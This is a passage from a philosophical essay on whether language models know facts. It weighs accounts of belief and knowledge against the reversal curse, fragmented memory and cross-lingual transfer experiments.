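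A more recent method comes closer to what Chalmers wants. It uses one probe to find the names of people in a model's internal activity, another to find countries, and a third to determine which person goes with which country. Together, the probes can recover a proposition such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy). Like the Othello experiments, though, this method recovers what the model has just read, not what it learned in training.

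For stored facts, Chalmers accepts fairly ordinary evidence of belief. If a model consistently gives the same answer, that suggests it has a belief, which is true or false depending on whether the answer is right. If the answer changes with the prompt, the model probably has no stable belief, a situation he compares to Schwitzgebel's in-between cases.

Chalmers talks about generalized attitudes, which don't require a mind. This avoids the common objection that a language model can't have beliefs because it has no mind. But even a thermostat has such attitudes, since it represents the temperature and has a goal, so they are very different from what most people mean by belief. Chalmers thinks they are still worth attributing when they help explain and predict what a system does. He also suspects "belief" covers several different notions, so that arguments about which of them is real belief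 are partly about words.

### What would count as evidence

The accounts differ more in what they would test than in how well a model must perform on the test. Several are accounts of belief or understanding, and would need an added condition, something like truth or justification, to be accounts of knowledge.

| Account | Evidence in its favor | What one correct forward answer shows |
|---|---|---|
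| True belief in a coherent system (Sartwell) | The model is confident of the fact and its consequences, and of nothing that contradicts it | Only that it favors the right answer |
| Justified true belief | Sound reasoning, or a training text that states the fact | Nothing about justification |
| Intellectual virtue (Zagzebski) | The answer comes from a process that aims at truth, not from a guess | Very little |
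| Correct predictions (Austin) | The model is usually right about relevant consequences | A first step |
| Knowledge as basic (Williamson, as Fierro and colleagues interpret him) | A distinct store of known facts | Nothing, unless everything the model says counts as known |
| Interpretationism (Dennett) | Attributing the belief predicts behavior better than simpler hypotheses do | Weak support |
| Dispositions (Schwitzgebel) | The model gives the fact when asked and when it bears on other questions | One part of the pattern |
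| Ordinary description (Cappelen and Dever) | The model answers questions in the everyday sense | Good evidence of knowledge |
| Tacit knowledge (Davies, Budding) | Changing one mechanism changes every answer that depends on the fact, and no others | Nothing about the mechanism |
| Belief-like representation (Herrmann and Levinstein) | An internal marker of truth that is accurate, coherent, uniform and in use | Almost nothing |
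| State-of-the-world understanding (Beckmann and Queloz) | A link between representations of things produces the answer | Nothing, until we know what produced it |
| Propositional attitudes (Chalmers) | Stable answers, and internal states that carry the proposition and affect behavior | Some support, if the answer is stable |

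## Does one-way recall show word association instead of knowledge?

Someone who doubts that language models know facts can build a short argument on the reversal curse:

1. Whoever knows that A is B can also say who or what is B.
2. Language models often can't do this, even for facts they recall in the forward direction.
3. So they don't know these facts. They have only associations between strings of words.

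The skeptic's argument is appealing because it seems to need no theory of knowledge. Ma and colleagues find a milder criticism in earlier research, that models memorize individual facts instead of learning higher-level rules. People who make that criticism accept that models have the facts, which the skeptic denies.

### One fact or two?

Step 1 looks obvious because "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is the mother of Tom Cruise" and "Tom Cruise is a child of Mary Lee Pfeiffer" seem to report the same fact. Philosophers call a relation that holds in the opposite direction a converse, as "below" is the converse of "above". Whether a relation and its converse give us one fact or two is an old dispute, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relations* (2016) lists three principles at the center of it:

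- Converses: every relation that can hold one way without holding the other has a distinct converse.
- Identity: a relation and its converse produce the same state of affairs. The cat's being on top of the mat just is the mat's being underneath the cat.
- Uniqueness: no state of affairs comes from more than one relation.

Each claim is plausible, but they can't all be true. If the cat and the mat are in a single state, and a single state comes from a single relation, then "on top of" and "underneath" can't be two relations. Kit Fine used this problem in 2000 to argue against the view that relations have a built-in direction.

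Timothy Williamson argued in *Converse relations* (1985) that a relation and its converse must be the same relation. If they were different, "is the mother of" could stand for a relation that runs from parent to child, with the first name marking its start, or for one that runs from child to parent, with the first name marking its end. Every sentence would be true in the same circumstances either way, so nothing in how we speak could settle which relation we mean. Other philosophers reject the argument. Some give up Identity because they think intuitions about cats and mats are weak evidence, and some give up Uniqueness.

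None of these positions helps the skeptic. If there is only one fact, a model that knows it in the forward direction already knows it, so its trouble with the reverse question must be trouble with recall. If there are two facts, the model may know one without the other, even though they necessarily go together, because people often miss necessary consequences of what they know. The skeptic could reply that a model with one-way recall never knew the single fact. But this assumes that knowing a fact means being able to produce it in either direction, and step 1 was supposed to be obvious without that assumption.

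### Knowing something under one description

A person can also know a single fact under one description and not under another. In Gottlob Frege's example, the evening star and the morning star are both the planet Venus, but someone who hasn't learned this may know that the evening star is a planet and doubt that the morning star is. Frege argued that this is possible because the two names present the same object in different ways.

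This doesn't apply neatly to Tom Cruise and his mother, because the forward and reverse questions involve the same two names. It would apply only if being the subject of a question and being the answer to one were two ways of presenting a person. That sounds far-fetched for people, but Wang and Sun suspect that language models do something similar and may represent Paris differently as a subject and as an answer. The blog post *Is the Reversal Curse a generalization problem?* describes a closer human case, in which its author can often picture a face on hearing a name but struggles to put a name to a face.

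Step 1 also depends on what "is" means. Under Bertrand Russell's analysis, "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of 'Abyssal Melodies'" means that exactly one person composed it and that person is Hawthorne. "Anya was born in Princeton" doesn't imply that only one person was born there. Jeon and colleagues warn that swapping A and B without a proper inverse relation may test whether a model reverses statements that it shouldn't.

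*Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) extends this objection by arguing that sentences in natural language are rarely reversible, even when they look symmetric. "A mental illness is the same as a physical illness" means something different from "A physical illness is the same as a mental illness", and "night and day" suggests a contrast while "day and night" suggests something that never stops. Training on such sentences gives a model little basis for treating them as symmetric.

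That point about sentences is good, but it applies less to facts. The two sentences about illness differ in emphasis, but the question of who composed "Abyssal Melodies" has the same answer whatever the emphasis. So the skeptic should restrict step 1 to descriptions that fit exactly one thing, as those of the invented celebrities do.

### Jack and apartment 23-H

Even with that restriction, step 1 isn't true of people. In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) describe Jack, who rarely sees his neighbor Beatrice Ogden. When asked how he knows her, he immediately replies that she's the person in 23-H. When asked for the name of the person in 23-H, he says he knows it but can't answer.

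They compare Jack's memory to a phone book. In the early 1980s, hackers prized reverse phone books, which list the same entries by number instead of by name. A hacker with one could immediately find who had a given number, while someone with an ordinary phone book might have to read through hundreds of pages. Both books contain the same information, but each makes it accessible for a different purpose.

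Another of Elga and Rayo's examples is the puzzle of whether any English word ends in "mt". Most people have to think about it, although they know the word "dreamt" and can spell it. Someone who hears the solution might well think "I knew that already". On Elga and Rayo's account, information that the person already had becomes available for a new purpose when they solve the puzzle.

They conclude that a list of what someone believes can't predict which questions that person will answer. If we say that Jack believes Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, we predict that he can answer both questions, and if we deny it, we predict that he can answer neither. We might say instead that Jack gains the belief only when he hears her name, but then we have to explain why it comes to him so easily. Elga and Rayo think any workable description has to specify what information is available under which conditions.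 They do this with an access table. Here is a simplified one for the Llama 3 model that Lin and colleagues trained on invented celebrities, for facts with the name first:

| Condition | Information the model can usually use |
|---|---|
| It gets the name and has to describe the person | That Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time" |
| It gets the description and has to supply the name | None that is relevant |
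| It gets the description and four names to choose from | That Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time" |

Elga and Rayo say the conditions in such a table must be broad enough to describe the person's behavior systematically, because otherwise we could explain anything by adding rows. This requirement also helps to separate string associations from directed ones. If one row covers every wording of the forward question, it is informative to say that the model has the information, but if each wording needs its own row, the table is only a list of memorized responses.

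The table doesn't show what causes the pattern, since Elga and Rayo deliberately say nothing about the mechanism. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes their approach, which divides a person's information among several states, from one that explains limited access by how the person processes representations. The two-fact memory for Paris and Tokyo fits the processing approach better, because its matrix held all the information needed to answer the reverse question, but a transformer had no way to run the multiplication backwards.

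The skeptic has a good reply to the example of Jack. Jack feels that he knows the name and would probably find it if he had longer to think, whereas GPT-3 gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. So the skeptic can weaken step 1 to the much more plausible claim that anyone who knows that A is B will at least lean toward A when given B.

The puzzle about "dreamt" casts doubt on this version too. Before solving it, many people probably don't favor "dreamt" over other words. They solve it by thinking of words and checking how each one ends, which is a forward lookup from the word to its spelling. A model that picks Daphne Barrington from four names may be doing much the same. We say people knew how "dreamt" ends without requiring a backward link, so it would be odd to require one of a model.

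### How far the failure reaches

The "often" in step 2 covers very different failure rates. Models given ordinary training on invented facts in one order almost always fail to recall them in the other, but GPT-5, even without thinking, failed only in reverse on roughly one encoded fact in six. The skeptic's argument applies directly to those facts, but it is no reason to doubt that GPT-5 knows the rest.

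*Is the Reversal Curse a generalization problem?* suggests that models struggle to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son because her name rarely appears in the training text. Learning what follows her name helps a model with far fewer predictions than learning facts about Tom Cruise. A stranger asked the same question without any context probably couldn't answer it either. This is one blogger's hypothesis, but it agrees with the training experiments, in which models learned to recall an item from a cue only when training required it.

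The post concludes that the reversal curse is a problem with recalling facts, not with reasoning, because models can reverse a fact when it is in the prompt. That answers people who took the curse as proof that models can't reason, but it doesn't answer the skeptic, because being able to recall a fact is a large part of what we ordinarily mean by knowing it.

### What a reverse question can't tell apart

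Step 3 has a bigger problem. A string association and a directed association both fail on reverse questions, so the failure can't show which of them a model has. Suppose (with invented numbers) that we start out thinking a string association, a directed association and a direction-neutral representation are equally likely. The first two always fail in reverse, and the last fails 20% of the time because recall sometimes goes wrong. We then ask about the same fact in a language in which the model has never read it. A string association gives the right answer 5% of the time and the other two give it 50% of the time. Bayes' theorem yields these probabilities:

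| What the weights hold | At the start | After a reverse failure | Then a success in the other language | Or a failure there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String association | 33% | 45% | 8% | 61% |
| Directed association | 33% | 45% | 77% | 32% |
| Direction-neutral representation | 33% | 9% | 15% | 6% |

The reverse failure is evidence against a direction-neutral representation, but it doesn't favor either of the other two explanations. Asking in another language helps distinguish them, because it changes nearly all the words but keeps the things they refer to. Correct recall in the other language would be strong evidence against a string association, while failure would be weaker evidence for one, because the model might not recognize the name in that language.

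### The same fact in another language

Such tests support the skeptic's view more than one might expect. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) took a model trained on English and trained it further on Persian text with certain facts removed. If the model could still give those facts in Persian, it must have learned them from English. They tested 500 facts, including Albert Einstein's death in Princeton. For each one, the model had to give the true Persian sentence a higher probability than four false ones.

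The strictest version of the experiment removed every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject of a fact. A large majority of the facts the model had learned in English then failed to carry over to Persian. Deleting only the sentences that contained both the subject and the answer left some of the information in place, so in looser tests, facts learned in Persian can look like transfer from English.

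The choice of wrong answers also mattered. If they are random, a model can match a Persian name with an Iranian city without knowing anything about the person. When Oji and colleagues used other Iranian cities as the wrong answers, the apparent transfer dropped considerably. Facts about subjects from the Persian-speaking world, which appear far less often in English text, hardly transferred, although those about the most frequently mentioned subjects transferred moderately well.

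Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, measured how much reading a fact in one language helps a model in another. They invented 2,048 facts, such as that Cultramive is a company that sells silver-plated bicycles, and wrote varied documents about each. They then trained models from scratch on two languages, and each fact appeared between 0 and 1,000 times in each language. For languages $A$ and $B$, they fitted the equation

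$$\mathrm{acc}_A = \alpha + \beta_A N_A + \beta_B N_B + \varepsilon,$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_A$ is accuracy on questions in language $A$, $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the numbers of times the fact appeared in each language, and $\varepsilon$ is the error. The ratio $\beta_B / \beta_A$ is the value of reading the fact once in the other language, compared with reading it once in the language of the question.

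The ratio for English and Arabic was 0.9% in a model with 360 million weights, averaged over both directions. The model would have needed about 110 documents in one language to gain as much as it would from one document in the other. The ratio was 1.9% for English and Russian, and 5.9% in a model with 7 billion weights.

Languages differ in grammar, script and much else, so Gaber and colleagues also trained models on two copies of English. The copies were identical except that every token had a different number in each, so to the model they had no words in common. They then let the copies share part of each token's vector. (Ratios slightly below zero are noise.)

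| Two copies of English | Value of reading a fact in the other copy |
|---|---|
| Separate tokens, 360 million weights | −2.6% |
| Separate tokens, 7 billion weights | −1.5% |
| 20% of each token's vector shared | 8.6% |
| 50% of each token's vector shared | 82.7% |
| Vectors identical at the start, then free to change | 78.6% |

The models learned each copy separately and never connected them. Even when matching tokens started with identical vectors, training made those vectors diverge somewhat. In a related experiment, Gaber and colleagues replaced each Arabic word with an English counterpart, and the ratio for English and Arabic rose from 0.9% to as much as 12.6%. So the separate vocabularies are an obstacle, though probably not the only one.

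This is the skeptic's best evidence. If a model knew something about the company itself, its answers shouldn't depend so much on which tokens it had read. But the models had learned the facts from varied documents and answered new questions about them, so they had more than a link between fixed sequences of words. They had no sign that two names belonged to the same company.

People can also have beliefs about one thing under two names without connecting them. Saul Kripke imagined a Frenchman, Pierre, who hears in France that "Londres" is pretty and believes it. He later moves to an ugly part of London, learns English from his neighbors, and comes to believe that "London" is not pretty. He doesn't realize that the two names refer to the same city. It's hard to say exactly what Pierre believes about London, but nobody would conclude that he has only associations between words. A skeptic can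 fairly reply that Pierre has seen London, while these models had only text.

Models sometimes fail to answer a question in one language because they don't recall a fact they have stored. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) reports that prompting models to explore a question through other languages brought out facts they had missed when asked directly, with no change to the weights. This doesn't show that the languages share a representation, since a model could translate the question back into English and then use an association between English words. The method also helped with facts that were available in the language of the question, so part of the gain didn't come from crossing between languages.

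Evidence for shared representations comes mainly from studying the internals of larger models. Besides the pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge, Beckmann and Queloz describe one for eyes that responds to the word in several languages, to the colon in ":)" and to computer code that draws eyes. A pattern like that seems unlikely to be tied to one string. But its existence does not show that all the facts a model has stored about eyes or bridges are attached to such patterns.

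Beckmann and Queloz also report that when researchers removed the parts of a model's weights that matter only for a few inputs, the model largely lost its ability to recite texts word for word and to answer factual questions from memory. It could still reason and answer questions about a text in front of it. Facts may therefore depend on the same sort of weights as recitation, which a skeptic could cite as evidence of word association. That evidence is weak, because a fact about one person matters for only a few inputs whether the model links words or the things they refer to.

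Together, the findings make it likely that large models store facts about famous subjects as one-way associations between things rather than between words. For rare facts in small models, the skeptic may well be right that the fact stays tied to the words of one language. Neither conclusion relies on evidence from reverse questions.

### Putting a thought to other uses

The skeptic has a better argument, based on what it takes to have a thought. Gareth Evans proposed in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) that thinkers must be able to recombine the parts of their thoughts, which he called the generality constraint. Someone who can think that Anna is tall and that Ben is hungry must also be able to think that Anna is hungry and that Ben is tall. If a model can produce Mary Lee Pfeiffer's name only as the answer to a question about her son, perhaps it has no thought about her.

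But the constraint is about which thoughts someone can entertain, not which ones they can recall. Jack can entertain the thought that the person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden, and he would understand it at once if someone told him. Similarly, when a prompt states a fact, models can answer questions about it in either direction. So one-way recall alone doesn't violate the constraint.

The skeptic could point to a more specific failure, in which a model retrieves "Rome" as an answer but can't use what it retrieved to think further about Rome. This would happen if its representation of Rome as an answer were unrelated to its representation of Rome as a subject, and it would come close to violating the constraint. Models can sometimes use a retrieved item to start another lookup, as when they go from Dallas to Texas to Austin, but they often fail unless they write down the intermediate answer.

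In discussing tacit knowledge, Budding mentions a related point from Evans, that we can use a belief in a wide range of situations. A rat that avoids a food that once made it sick has a useful disposition, but a person who believes the food is poisonous can also warn a friend, lock it away or murder someone with it. By this standard, a fact that a model can produce only in answer to one kind of question looks more like the rat's disposition, which is a serious objection to counting it as a belief. But the direction of recall is only a small part of how widely a model can use a fact. A model that recalls a fact only forwards might still use it to plan a trip or correct a mistake, and one that recalls it both ways might do neither.

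### Two entries for one fact

The skeptic can also question whether reverse recall would show knowledge. Coda-Forno and colleagues found signs that models trained to answer in both directions store two separate entries. They warn that a change in training can improve reversal without producing the generalization we would expect from a unified concept. So a model that passes the test may only have learned a second association.

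This reply weakens the original argument. Step 1 used the ability to answer both questions to distinguish knowledge from word association, and that test fails if two associations can produce the same ability. The reply may also imply that people don't know some of the things we normally say they know, since the experiments on related word pairs suggest that people sometimes store two links as well. Storing a fact separately in each direction doesn't make the information worse, just as a phone book that listed everyone by name and again by number would be no less informative for having two entries per person.

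Two entries for the same fact can contradict each other, which is troubling. After an edit, a model may name a new capital for a country but still give the old answer when asked the question the other way round. A person who learns that Beatrice Ogden has moved to another apartment would normally stop saying that she lives in 23-H, however the subject came up. A better test for the skeptic is therefore whether a genuine correction in one direction also changes the answer in the other, rather than whether a model can answer both questions.

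### How each account judges a one-way fact

Consider a model that names Tom Cruise's mother correctly under any wording, but shows no sign of the fact when asked about her son. The accounts of knowledge and belief from the previous section reach quite different verdicts. These are applications of each account's conditions, not verdicts the philosophers gave themselves:

| Account | Verdict on the one-way fact | What could change it |
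|---|---|---|
| Sartwell | Not known, because the model lacks confidence in something that follows from it | Confidence in the reversed statement when the model sees it |
| Justified true belief | May be known | Whether the model has a justification |
| Zagzebski | May be known | Whether the process behind the answer aims at truth |
| Austin | May be known, despite one missed consequence | How many other relevant consequences the model gets right |
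| Williamson | No verdict from recall alone | An independent way to tell what the model knows |
| Dennett | Believed, if that predicts the model's behavior better than a mere link does | Predictions about new situations |
| Schwitzgebel | In between | How much of the usual pattern of dispositions is present |
| Cappelen and Dever | Known | Evidence that the model was guessing |
| Davies and Budding | Tacitly known for forward questions only | One mechanism that serves both directions |
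| Herrmann and Levinstein | No verdict from recall alone | Whether an internal marker of truth treats both statements alike |
| Beckmann and Queloz | Understood, if the link joins representations of things | Evidence that it joins only words |
| Chalmers | Probably believed, if the answer is stable | Answers that change with the prompt |

Elga and Rayo report that David Lewis tentatively held that a person knows something if any one compartment of their mind knows it. If a model's forward recall counts as such a compartment, the model knows the fact. Elga and Rayo reject the corresponding principle for belief as too simple. They follow Schwitzgebel and ask whether someone's access table, which lists the information available to them for each purpose, predicts enough of the behavior that people associate with the belief. By that test, a model might believe a fact that it can use in many ways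 but not in reverse, but it doesn't believe one that it can only recite.

Some of these disagreements are about evidence. Beckmann and Queloz could settle their dispute with the skeptic over a particular fact by finding out whether the link the model uses to recall it connects words or the things those words refer to. An interpretationist and a skeptic could compare how well their hypotheses predict what the model does next.

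Other disagreements are about how to use the word "know", so no experiment could settle them. Meng and colleagues count a fact as known if the model gives it in response to differently worded prompts, while Calderon and colleagues also require reverse recall. The two groups could agree on all of the model's answers and weights and still disagree about whether it knows who Tom Cruise's mother is.

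We can avoid part of this dispute by describing what someone knows in terms of a question, as we often do in everyday English. Jack knows where Beatrice Ogden lives, but he can't tell us who lives in 23-H. Similarly, we can say that GPT-4 knew who Tom Cruise's mother was but didn't know who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was. It sounds as though both questions should have been equally easy only if we also say that GPT-4 knew *that* Pfeiffer was Cruise's mother.
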